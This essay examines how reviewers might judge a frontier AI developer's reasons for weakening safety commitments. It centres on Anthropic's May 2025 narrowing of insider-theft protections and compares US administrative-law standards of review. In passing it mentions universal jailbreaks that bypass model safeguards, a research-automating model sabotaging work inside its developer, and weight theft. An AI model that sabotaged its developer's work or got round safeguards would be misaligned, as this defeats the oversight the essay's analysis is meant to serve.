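# Who could review a frontier AI developer's justification for weakening a safety commitment, and how deferentially

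## A developer's reasons and the idea of a standard of review

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, which names the catastrophic risks the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply once a model reaches a given level of capability. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can revise them, sometimes in ways that require less of the company, and they often give a reason. A court, a government testing body, a regulator, an auditor or the company's own board might judge whether that reason is good enough. Any of these reviewers would also have to decide how far to trust the developer's technical judgment, since the developer knows its models better than they do.

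### What a framework promises and how it weakens

The core of a frontier safety framework is a conditional promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* as a commitment to have safeguards of matching strength in place if a measure of risk reaches a threshold. They think a developer that cannot provide those safeguards should commit to pausing.

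A developer can loosen a safety commitment by raising the threshold that triggers a safeguard, narrowing the safeguard, or interpreting the commitment's wording more loosely. Anthropic's change log has examples of all three. In October 2024 the company in effect raised a threshold. It stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself autonomously as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it had come to believe that the capability, at the level first considered, did not call for those safeguards. In May 2025 the company narrowed a safeguard. In July 2026 it clarified the term "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, on which one of its thresholds depends. It decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools were making that progress far faster than it would otherwise be.

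Revisions can also loosen a safety commitment, and this is sometimes right because early thresholds were partly guesses. But it is hard to tell whether a developer is correcting a poorly set threshold or backing away from its commitment.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 change of May 2025

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One ASL-3 standard covered misuse by customers, and the other covered theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

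The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most would-be thieves, including its own employees, with an exception in a footnote. In version 2.1, effective March 31, 2025, Anthropic committed to mitigating "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective May 14, limited this commitment to "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

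The new footnote gives "sophisticated" an unusual definition, based on access with no mention of skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access to them. Anthropic repeated the word in its change log and on its website without the definition, so someone who read only those could easily have pictured a much smaller group of people. On the website, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as "a minor revision".

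Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated the ASL-3 standards for the first time. Longterm Wiki's copy of the announcement is dated May 22, 2025.

Anthropic argued in its change log that neither of the two capability thresholds requiring ASL-3 security justified protection against these insiders. For the weapons threshold, it said the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It argued that a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards across the board, is more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights add little to the risk. The other threshold concerned a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company wrote that the danger there is mainly that the model sabotages work inside the company, which involves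 no theft.

This argument is substantive but short, and its second half seems inconsistent with the policy. Anthropic required ASL-3 security at the researcher threshold. If weight theft hardly matters at that threshold, it is hard to see why Anthropic required that security.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected to the reasoning the day after the announcement. Outsiders did not know how many employees the new category covered, and he guessed it could be a large share of the technical staff. He argued that organized criminals, whom the standard still promised to keep out, typically break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. Thieves might also want the weights for reasons unrelated to weapons, and the model could then spread widely. He added that ASL-3 security had to last until a model reached the next threshold, by which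 time the model might be speeding up AI research and be well worth stealing.

Greenblatt also objected to the timing. Anthropic had explained why the weaker requirement was acceptable, but not why it made the change days before a model had to meet it. The natural suspicion was that the company's security met the new wording but not the old, in which case it might have been in breach of its own policy before the change. Greenblatt also listed innocent explanations. The company might have met the old requirement with stopgap measures that were too burdensome to maintain, or a late security assessment might have exposed a gap that the company then covered temporarily. He could not tell from outside which explanation was true. He did not think the immediate danger from Opus 4 was large.

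One commenter replied that developers often understand a risk properly only as it arrives, so an honest company might well weaken a safety standard late. That seems right, but the commenter conceded that an outsider cannot tell an honest late revision from a convenient one. A late change also leaves nobody time to object. The commenter suggested a short public comment period before a change takes effect.

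Anthropic's policy still has no such period. As of December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, effective July 8, as the latest. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body. The company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, though under version 2.2 it had promised to publish before that day, and it logs the differences. No clause sets out when a weakening is acceptable. The closest is a passage in which Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its published list of safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them.

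The promise has changed more than the procedure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone. Its reason is that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that can automate AI research, it now lists robust protection against malicious insiders, even those with the highest access, as a recommendation for the industry. Its own plan for such models includes logging critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behavior by insiders.

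### The duty to publish a justification

No US statute on safety frameworks obliged Anthropic to explain the footnote. California's governor later signed such a statute, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to post the new version where the public can easily find it, along with its reasons for the change.

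The clause sets no test for an adequate justification. A developer need not cite evidence, answer objections or explain the timing of the change, and a single paragraph might be enough. It also need not give its reasons in advance, so the public may first read them weeks after the change. The duty applies only to material modifications, and the developer makes the initial judgment about whether a modification is material. If the clause had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic could have argued that its revision was minor and therefore not covered, and its change-log entry would probably have satisfied the clause anyway. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but publishing a bad reason is not obviously a violation. Anthropic also now handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily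 change the framework that the statute covers.

Some of this looseness is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a way of producing evidence, with companies designing their own risk practices and disclosing what supports them, and government bodies checking the claims. The report treats some choices as still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

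In almost the same words as California's law, the New York Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a justification within thirty days of a material modification but sets no test of adequacy. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for a repeat violation at $3 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. The New York act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. So a developer may not lie in its justification, but a sincere, weak argument seems to break no rule. The developer may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, provided it describes the redaction and keeps the full text for five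 years. It might, for example, redact the number of employees who can access the model weights.

Simply requiring developers to give reasons would improve on some past practice. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Their December 2025 study also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. They note that when a company keeps no change log and gives no reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a lowering of standards. The study graded documents, so it does not show that practice weakened too. By comparison, the ASL-3 change looks well documented, because Anthropic dated it, logged it and gave a reason. A reviewer would have had that record to examine,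 but would still have had to decide how strictly to judge the reason.

### From fresh decision to near-total deference

A standard of review is the legal rule that determines how closely one body examines a decision another body has already made.

Suppose a student appeals against the mark on an essay. The university could have a second examiner mark it without seeing the first mark. It could ask the head of department to check that the first examiner's comments follow the marking scheme and fit what the student wrote, and to let the mark stand if they do. Or it could check only that the examiner added up the points correctly and had no personal stake in the result. The first procedure might change a mark that the other two would leave in place.

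Marking from scratch corresponds to de novo review, in which the reviewer decides the question afresh. Other standards require more deference, which means accepting another body's judgment because of who made it, even where the reviewer might have decided otherwise. A head of department who reads the essay and agrees with the mark is not deferring. The business judgment rule of US corporate law is near the most deferential end of the scale. Under it, courts presume that disinterested, informed directors acting in good faith decided properly. The arbitrary-and-capricious test, under which US courts set aside unreasoned decisions by government agencies, falls in between. Judges have applied that test both strictly and gently, so its name alone does not establish how deferential the review will be. Neither state's justification clause specifies how much deference a reviewer should show.

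### Facts, predictions and values

A reviewer can treat different parts of a justification differently. Anthropic's remark that the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of theft "does not significantly affect the risk level" raises three kinds of question.

Three questions here are factual: how many employees are involved, which systems "process model weights", and whether Anthropic's security met the old standard on the day it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. A reviewer with access to Anthropic's internal records could answer most of them and would have little reason to take the company's word.

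Whether those employees could steal the weights, and whether a jailbreak is the more likely route to disaster, are technical predictions that no record settles. They depend on threat models, tests and the judgment of people who work with the systems every day, so this is where a developer has its best claim to deference. Some caution is still warranted, because the developer's predictions also determine whether it can release a product.

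Applying the word "significantly" requires a value judgment about how much added risk of a catastrophe is too much and what benefits would make it worth bearing. Knowing how a model works does not qualify a company to make that judgment for everyone else. Developers seldom state the judgment openly. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and the companies' thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable".

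The three are mixed together, and a value choice can be mistaken for a technical finding. Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to pause alone depends on a prediction about what competitors would do. It also depends on a view, which testing could not settle, about whether a company should be responsible for all the risk its models pose or only for the risk they add to everyone else's.

### Four questions for any reviewer

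A review's value depends largely on four things. The first is what triggers it, which could be a complaint, a lawsuit, a scheduled date, or the developer's own invitation. The second is what the reviewer can see, from the published text alone to internal test results and staff interviews. The third is how closely the reviewer examines the developer's reasons, which is the standard of review in the strict sense. The fourth is what the reviewer can do if those reasons are poor, from publishing a criticism to blocking a release.

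In May 2025 Anthropic's board had the strongest position under the policy, because a change needed its approval and it could have refused. No public document shows what the board saw of the company's security or how hard it questioned the reasoning. Greenblatt began on his own initiative and closely read the published policy and the change log, but he could only write about what he found. He added that criticism of this kind takes a lot of time, and that he had other concerns about AI companies that he had never made public.

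## Hard-look review of reasons

When a US federal agency drops a safety rule for poor reasons, a court can cancel the decision and make the agency reconsider. The court applies the arbitrary-and-capricious test from the Administrative Procedure Act, and lawyers call a demanding version of this test hard-look review. The Act applies to government agencies, so nobody could invoke it against Anthropic. But an auditor or a board could borrow hard-look review, since it is mainly a way of examining reasons. Its leading case also concerns a safety requirement that a regulator dropped within a year of the deadline for meeting it.

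### The seatbelt case

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required seatbelts in all new cars. Too few people wore them, so the department turned to "passive restraints", which protect occupants without their having to do anything: airbags, and automatic belts that stay attached to the door. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car standards for the department, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. One Secretary of Transportation had just suspended the passive restraint requirement, but his successor revived it that year and let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts.

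In 1981 a new administration reopened the rule, citing the car industry's difficulties, and then rescinded it. NHTSA said it did so because the industry's plans had changed. The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to fit automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of these belts. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and it thought $1 billion was too much to spend on such an uncertain benefit.

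Insurers sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court. The carmakers' association argued that dropping a rule is like declining to make one, which courts review more gently. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, disagreed. An existing rule embodies the agency's own informed judgment, so the agency owes a reasoned analysis when it reverses course. He then listed four faults that would normally make a decision arbitrary:

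- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely overlooked an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of view could account for it.

NHTSA lost mainly because it had not considered requiring airbags, which it still described as effective. If detachable belts were the problem, it could have disallowed them and required airbags instead, but "not one sentence" of its statement discussed that option. In court, the lawyers defending the rescission offered reasons for not requiring airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. White refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them when it made its decision. All nine justices agreed on this point.

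NHTSA had also dismissed belts that spool out to let the occupant escape but cannot be detached. It grouped them with the ignition interlock, a device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants buckled up and was so unpopular that Congress banned it in 1974. A spooling belt does not interfere with the car, and in 1978 NHTSA had accepted one as easy to escape from, so it could change its position but had to explain why.

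The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. In surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits, 34% of people with manual belts used them, compared with 84% of people with automatic belts. NHTSA discounted these figures because the cars had interlocks and their buyers were unusual. White deferred to NHTSA on this because judging whether a field study applies more widely falls within the agency's expertise. But he faulted NHTSA for ignoring inertia. Someone who reattaches an automatic belt stays protected until they detach it again, and between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts sometimes.

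Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model". He linked the change to the election of a new president, which he considered a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing costs and benefits. Judges who agree on the test can still disagree about how much explanation is enough. A frontier developer could not use Rehnquist's argument about elections, because no voters chose its new priorities.

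White accepted that an agency may drop a rule because it seriously doubts the rule will work. But the agency has to explain the available evidence and, in general, why it is acting before looking for more. It cannot simply recite the words "substantial uncertainty".

Under this test, a judge may uphold a decision they think unwise, even if the explanation is somewhat unclear, as long as they can discern the agency's reasoning. An agency that loses can reach the same result again with better reasons. The Court did not decide whether cars should have airbags, so NHTSA's parent department could have tried this. Instead, according to a later brief from the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary of Transportation required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

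### Changing one's mind

In a dispute about swearing on television, the Supreme Court clarified what an agency must do when it changes position. The Federal Communications Commission had generally tolerated isolated expletives for years, but in 2004 it declared that even one could be indecent. An appeals court wanted the Commission to explain why its original reasons no longer held and why the new rule served the law at least as well as the old one.

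Justice Scalia wrote for a five-justice majority in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009) that an agency changing its policy must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position, and must have good reasons for the new policy. It need not prove that these reasons are better than the reasons for the old one. It owes a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have come to rely seriously on the old policy.

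Scalia also refused to fault the Commission for lacking evidence that nobody could obtain. No one could run a multiyear study in which some children heard indecent broadcasts and others heard none. He contrasted this with the seatbelt case, where useful data could be obtained.

### What judges should do with technical evidence

White left NHTSA to interpret the seatbelt surveys, but he had to understand them well enough to notice what the agency had missed. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), two D.C. Circuit judges had already argued over whether courts should attempt this. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. People also take in lead from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm done by car exhaust. A three-judge panel weighed the studies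 for itself and struck the rule down. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four.

The majority also went through the science in detail. In one experiment, volunteer prisoners breathed air with a high concentration of lead for 18 weeks, and the lead in their blood almost doubled. The manufacturers objected that the prisoners' blood lead never passed the level EPA considered a warning sign. The court replied that the manufacturers were in effect complaining that the experiment had ended before it poisoned anyone.

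Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judge Harold Leventhal both voted with the majority, and both thought the three-judge panel had gone too far. Bazelon concluded that scientific review by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". He thought judges with opposing views would reach plausible but simplistic verdicts about which studies deserved more weight. He wanted courts to insist on a process, including an orderly record, that opened the agency's reasoning to scientists and the public. He criticized EPA for leaving the court to work out which procedures the agency had followed, and said a record should show when each piece of information arrived and how the public could comment on it.

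Leventhal answered that a court cannot tell whether a decision is rational without understanding it. Judges already learned the technical background for patent cases, he argued, and reviewing an agency demanded less of them because they would uphold a rational decision even if they would have decided otherwise. Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. He thought no review at all would be better than "a charade" in which courts approved technical decisions they had not examined.

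Leventhal seems to have been right that courts cannot avoid the technical substance of the decisions they review. In *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government* (1983), Yellin argued that nobody can cleanly separate the technical part of such decisions from the rest. How much proof of harm to require depends both on statistics and on which mistake one would rather make. He described a case about asbestos-like fibers in the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota, in which the trial court hired a medical expert to help it understand the evidence. The expert proposed a standard of proof that erred toward whatever was best for the greatest number of people, which is an ethical position. A reviewer who hires technical experts could easily adopt their value judgments in the same way.

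Bazelon did not keep to his own approach either. As Yellin recounts, in 1982 he examined the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's treatment of the uncertainties of burying nuclear waste and found it deficient. The Supreme Court reversed him in *Baltimore Gas and Electric*, which is the source of the more deferential standard.

By then the Court had already taken away most of judges' power to require extra procedures, in an earlier round of the same litigation. That round concerned a rule on the environmental effects of reprocessing and disposing of nuclear fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission had published its staff's survey and heard from dozens of groups, but it had not allowed cross-examination or let opponents demand documents. Bazelon's court overturned the rule. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), Justice Rehnquist wrote for a unanimous Court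 that the Administrative Procedure Act generally sets the most procedure that judges may require of an agency making rules, though agencies can add more if they choose.

Rehnquist's reasons were largely practical. If judges could require whatever procedure looked best in hindsight, agencies would hold something like a trial every time to protect themselves. He also doubted that extra procedure automatically produces a better record. Courts could still ask whether the evidence and the reasons given at the time supported the rule. When the carmakers later cited this decision against any duty to consider airbags, White replied that he was requiring a reason for abandoning a technology that the existing rule already accepted, not prescribing a procedure.

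*Vermont Yankee* limits the procedures judges can impose, but a legislature can still require a public comment period before a developer weakens its framework, and a developer can adopt one itself. The openness Bazelon wanted would also let outside specialists supply expertise a reviewer lacks. Openness works less well for security, since a developer cannot safely publish a full account of how someone might steal its model weights. For a change like Anthropic's, someone with confidential access would have to do the reading Leventhal had in mind.

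### The May 2025 change under the four grounds

Anthropic's revised footnote excluded employees with access to systems that process model weights from the ASL-3 security standard. All four of White's grounds apply to this change, but a reviewer could test some of them much better than others using public documents.

Improper factors are the hardest to detect from outside. Congress tells an agency what to consider, but a developer largely decides this for itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says its safeguards should bring risk down "to acceptable levels" and that the company weighed the risks and benefits of developing frontier models when it set them. Launch convenience would be hard to defend as a reason under that policy. The timing of the change, just before the release of Claude Opus 4, is suspicious but proves little. Anthropic knew the deadline was coming, since its *Activating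 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began implementing the standard in anticipation of upcoming models. Only emails, drafts and board papers could show whether the release date motivated the change.

Public documents are most useful for finding what a justification overlooks, because the reviewer can compare the published reasons with the policy itself. The standard still promised protection against organized cybercrime and corporate espionage. As Greenblatt objected, such thieves can work through an employee's account, and the change log doesn't address this. The standard also listed "weight access minimization" among the controls Anthropic expected to use. If too many employees could reach the weights, the company could have reduced their access and kept the promise. This omission is probably the weakest point in Anthropic's case. It resembles the airbag problem, because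 the published reasons don't discuss an alternative that was already part of the standard.

Internal documents might still allow Anthropic to pass hard-look review. Its policy called for a model of the likely threats, a plan for revising that model, and a Safeguards Report on how it had implemented the protections. These documents are the closest equivalent to an agency's record. If they covered hacked insiders and reduced access before May 14, a reviewer could fairly count that as reasoning done at the time. A memo written after the criticism would not count, and neither would Anthropic's later experience. In its February 2026 account of its rewritten policy, Anthropic reported that implementing the ASL-3 standard "did prove feasible", but that describes the standard after the company had narrowed it.

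Outsiders can partly see a conflict with the evidence. The change log's dismissal of theft at the researcher threshold is hard to reconcile with the policy's own requirement at that threshold. Less obviously, Anthropic used different tests to exclude two groups of attackers from the standard. It excluded certain state-backed attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm, but it excluded the insiders because theft by them would supposedly add little to the overall risk. A reviewer could reasonably ask why the company changed the test.

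Anthropic also treated doubt about a model's abilities as a reason for protection, but apparently did not treat doubt about insiders the same way. When it activated the protections, it explained that its policy requires them unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the relevant threshold. To judge whether the facts contradicted Anthropic's claim that relatively few employees could steal the weights, a reviewer would need staff numbers, access logs and the results of security tests.

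Anthropic's reasons would probably count as plausible on the public documents alone. Informed people can disagree about whether a jailbreak or a theft is more likely to lead to disaster, and courts give weight to an expert body's predictions. Anthropic would also meet the basic requirement in *Fox*, that it show awareness of changing its position, because it logged the change and published the new wording. Calling the revision "minor" may have been misleading, but it does not suggest that the company was unaware of the change.

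Based on those documents, a strict reviewer would probably require a better explanation than the footnote gives. A reviewer as easily satisfied as the four dissenters in the seatbelt case might accept the footnote as written.

### Delay and defensive paperwork

Critics of hard-look review argue that it slows useful changes and leads agencies to write their explanations for judges. NHTSA is again the usual example. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that judicial second-guessing did much to drive the agency away from general rules and toward recalls of defective cars. McGarity and Wagner cite that conclusion in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, along with McGarity's warning that EPA may make policy less openly and at lower levels of the agency if it expects a lawsuit whenever it announces a general policy.

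A developer could respond similarly by writing a framework so vague that it never needs amending, or by moving the details into internal guidance that nobody outside the company reads. Either would be worse than a badly explained change that the public can see.

Demanding review can also delay stronger protections. In 1972 a court found that the test procedures for passive restraints were not "objective" enough to satisfy the statute, which left the requirement technically without force. The final ruling on EPA's lead limits came more than two years after the agency issued them.

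Courts usually ask for less than the critics fear. In 2003 McGarity and Wagner reviewed 30 years of legal challenges to the models EPA uses for health and environmental predictions. Courts generally tolerated simplified models and imperfect data as long as the agency explained them. EPA was more vulnerable when it left its simplifications unexplained or applied a model to a situation it did not fit. They treated decisions in which judges second-guessed policy choices as outliers, and advised agencies to explain themselves in advance. This should not be very burdensome for a body that has thought a change through.

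However, this only partly answers the objection. Mashaw and Harfst worried about the rules that agencies never attempted for fear of losing in court, and a survey of court cases cannot count those.

The history of Standard 208 is inconclusive. The passive restraint requirement returned after the Court's ruling, but its phase-in began four years after the deadline NHTSA had abandoned. Courts were only one cause of the delay. By 1983 the rule had gone through about 60 official notices, and successive Secretaries of Transportation had reversed one another. By October 1982 NHTSA was reporting that manufacturers could not practicably comply before September 1985.

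A developer might also need to make an urgent change before it has time to assemble a full justification. White left room for this, because he thought NHTSA had good enough reasons to suspend its standard while it studied the alternatives, though not to revoke it. Anthropic could have done something similar in May 2025 by announcing an exception for the insiders and setting an end date for it. It could have released Opus 4 on the same day, and would then have had to either justify a permanent change or restore the old protection.

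## Deference to technical judgment in Baltimore Gas and Electric (1983)

In Baltimore Gas and Electric, the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The Court decided the case in 1983, the same year it faulted NHTSA over seatbelts. Lawyers usually cite it as the source of the strongest form of deference to technical judgment. A developer defending a weaker safeguard would want the same deference from a reviewer, so the reasons the agency won matter here.

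### The zero in Table S-3

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as licensing a nuclear reactor. Every reactor needs fuel and leaves waste, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the effects of fuel supply and waste disposal once for all reactors. It published the estimates in Table S-3, which lists the resources used and pollutants released in supplying a typical reactor with fuel for a year and disposing of its waste. The boards that licensed individual reactors had to use these figures.

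The Commission's predecessor adopted the first version in 1974. That version gave no figure for the long-term effects of storing the most radioactive waste, because the agency's staff believed that someone would develop a way to isolate it. Elliott (2021), in *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science*, says the agency at first relied on the testimony of a single official, who was in charge of finding a disposal method. The government had already abandoned several disposal plans.

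In the final version, issued in 1979, the Commission predicted that the country would bury the waste in layers of salt several hundred meters down, and that nothing would escape once the repository was sealed, which became known as the "zero release" assumption. The Commission admitted that water might get in, dissolve the waste and carry it out, and it described the evidence that a suitable site existed as "tentative but favorable". It kept the assumption anyway, and it did not let licensing boards weigh the uncertainty, because the question was the same for every reactor and it saw no advantage in having each board reconsider it.

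The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and New York State challenged the table, and in 1982 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for them. The court reasoned that if the zero was a finding that buried waste posed no significant risk, it contradicted the Commission's own account of the uncertainty. If the zero was only a way to settle the question centrally, it kept every board from counting that uncertainty against a reactor, even though the Commission had not found the uncertainty insignificant or outweighed by other benefits.

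The Supreme Court reversed this decision 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), with Justice Powell not taking part. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, agreed that an agency must let significant environmental risks affect its decisions. She thought the Commission had done so when it concluded, for all reactors at once, that this uncertainty was too small to change any licensing decision. She gave three reasons why that conclusion was not arbitrary.

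First, the Commission was using the assumption only to license reactors, and it had separate programs for choosing a disposal method and a site. Second, the zero was one figure in a table that the Commission had designed to overstate harm. The Commission also assumed that the fuel canisters would corrode before the repository closed and that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape, so an overestimate of leaks before sealing could offset an underestimate afterwards.

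O'Connor's third and most famous reason was that the Commission was making predictions in its own specialty and "at the frontiers of science". She wrote that a court reviewing such a scientific judgment "must generally be at its most deferential", more so than when reviewing a simple finding of fact.

That sentence is misleading on its own, because O'Connor had already examined what the Commission disclosed. The Commission had published a statement explaining how a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging might let water in, and why it thought the danger was small. It had also referred readers to staff reports that modeled the flow of contaminated water. Two commissioners had published their own reservations. One of them, Gilinsky, thought the Commission should openly confront whether to license any reactors at all given the waste problem, instead of hiding its answer behind a table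 of numbers. Even so, he found it "virtually inconceivable" that the table should decide an individual license.

NRDC had also never challenged the prediction. It objected to how the Commission handled its doubts about the prediction, so the Court did not have to trust the agency on disputed science. O'Connor still asked whether the Commission had considered the relevant factors and connected the facts to its choice, much as White did in the seatbelt case. She ended by calling the zero-release assumption "a policy judgment", which does not fit well with her description of it as a scientific determination.

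The United States never built the repository. When Elliott wrote in 2021, the waste was still in pools at reactors around the country, mainly because local people opposed the proposed sites. Nobody had disclosed a significant leak. The geological prediction therefore remains untested, but the expectation that the country would find and use a site proved wrong. Finding and using one depended on politics at least as much as on geology, and nuclear regulators have no special expertise in politics. Anthropic's forecast of how its competitors would behave if it paused alone is similarly outside its technical specialty.

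### "No look" review

Elliott, a law professor who once clerked for Bazelon and later served as general counsel of the EPA, thinks the result may have been right but that O'Connor's sentence did great damage. He argues that it was unnecessary to the outcome and that no court has explained how "most deferential" differs from the deference agencies already receive. Lower courts then ignored the sentence's qualifications, applying it to findings that were not predictions and to agencies working outside their specialty. Elliott calls the result "no look" review, a phrase he takes from a 1983 article by Donald Stever. In such a review, a court says the subject is scientific, cites *Baltimore Gas* and upholds the agency without answering the challenger's arguments.

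Elliott's main example is *Hayward v. Department of Labor* (2008). A man had died of cancer after exposure to radiation at a government facility, and his widow sought compensation. She had to show that the radiation had more likely than not caused the cancer. The department relied on a computer program that estimated this probability and refused to consider her argument that the cancer was so rare that nothing else was likely to have caused it. The cause of the cancer was a question about a past event, and Elliott found no sign that the department had special expertise in radiation and cancer. By his account, the appeals court cited *Baltimore Gas* and did not analyze her argument.

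Elliott argues that courts should review an agency's decision more closely when the science is unsettled. Established facts limit what an agency can reasonably decide, so its policy preferences matter more when the facts are uncertain, and a court should want to know what those preferences were. Early findings are also more likely to change, so it is more important for the agency to record what it believed and why.

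Extra deference to science also gives agencies a reason to pass off policy choices as scientific ones. The law professor Wendy Wagner named this the "science charade" in 1995. If a reviewer deferred to a developer on threat models but not on acceptable risk, the developer would likewise have a reason to present its view of acceptable risk as a conclusion about threats.

Written reasons can be misleading. Elliott recalls that at the EPA, the lawyer who drafted the official explanation for a decision was almost never in the room when the agency's head made it. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1970s, said that its published reasons for awarding airline routes were "a work of fiction". Courts rarely check whether such statements give the real reasons. Elliott would let them find out whether the agency's own scientists disagreed with the decision, because it makes little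 sense to defer to an agency's expertise if its experts disagreed.

He proposes four checks that a judge can apply to technical decisions without deciding which scientists are right. The court should ask whether the agency considered the issue in depth, whether it explained its reasoning adequately, whether existing science gives its conclusion at least modest support, and whether it documented the scientific basis well enough for someone to reconsider the decision if the science changes.

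Anthropic's published entry on the May 2025 change would do badly on the last two checks. The company cited no evidence that theft by insiders adds little risk. It also did not say what evidence would change its mind, so a later reader could not tell when the decision should be reconsidered. Its internal files may cover these points better.

### The case for deferring

*Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler 2021) gives four arguments for courts to defer to agencies on science. Agencies employ specialists who spend years on problems that a judge sees once. They can keep up with new findings. Their scientific judgments are intertwined with policy choices that the law assigns to them. Finally, Congress gave the task of making these judgments to agencies rather than courts. Adler finds these arguments strong in ordinary cases, but not when an agency restricts constitutional rights.

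He also shows that a court can defer to an agency's technical judgment and still check its reasoning. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit considered the EPA's limits on ground-level ozone. Some studies suggested that this ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so reducing it might cause more skin cancer. The EPA had given the studies no weight, reasoning that its task was to protect people from breathing polluted air. The court sent the rule back because the statute required the agency to consider all identifiable effects on health. The EPA then examined the studies, found the evidence too weak to justify a looser limit and kept its standard, which the court upheld.

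In a 1994 case, the EPA had used a model to classify an industrial chemical as a high risk to people who might inhale it. The model treated the chemical as a gas, but uncontradicted evidence showed that it was solid at the temperatures in question. The same court said that an agency may use an imperfect model without justifying it again for each chemical, but may not use one that bears no rational relationship to the chemical. A reviewer of AI developers could draw a workable rule from both cases. A company could decide how much weight to give a piece of evidence, but it could not ignore the evidence or keep an assumption it knew to be false.

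Emily Hammond takes a position between Elliott's and the strongest claims for deference. In *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review as Translation* (2011), published under her earlier name, Meazell, she argued that courts do not need a special standard for science because ordinary hard-look review already defers to expertise. She restated the argument in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (2024). A judge can ask why an agency preferred one study to another without choosing between them. After working through the record, the judge has to describe it in ordinary language. Hammond sees this as translation, which helps legislators and the public supervise an agency whose own documents they could not follow.

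Close review may also improve an agency's work. Hammond cites Elizabeth Fisher, Pasky Pascual and Wendy Wagner, who studied several decades of litigation over the EPA's air-quality standards. They concluded that judges may have made the agency's decisions more rigorous and easier to review by insisting that it set its own criteria.

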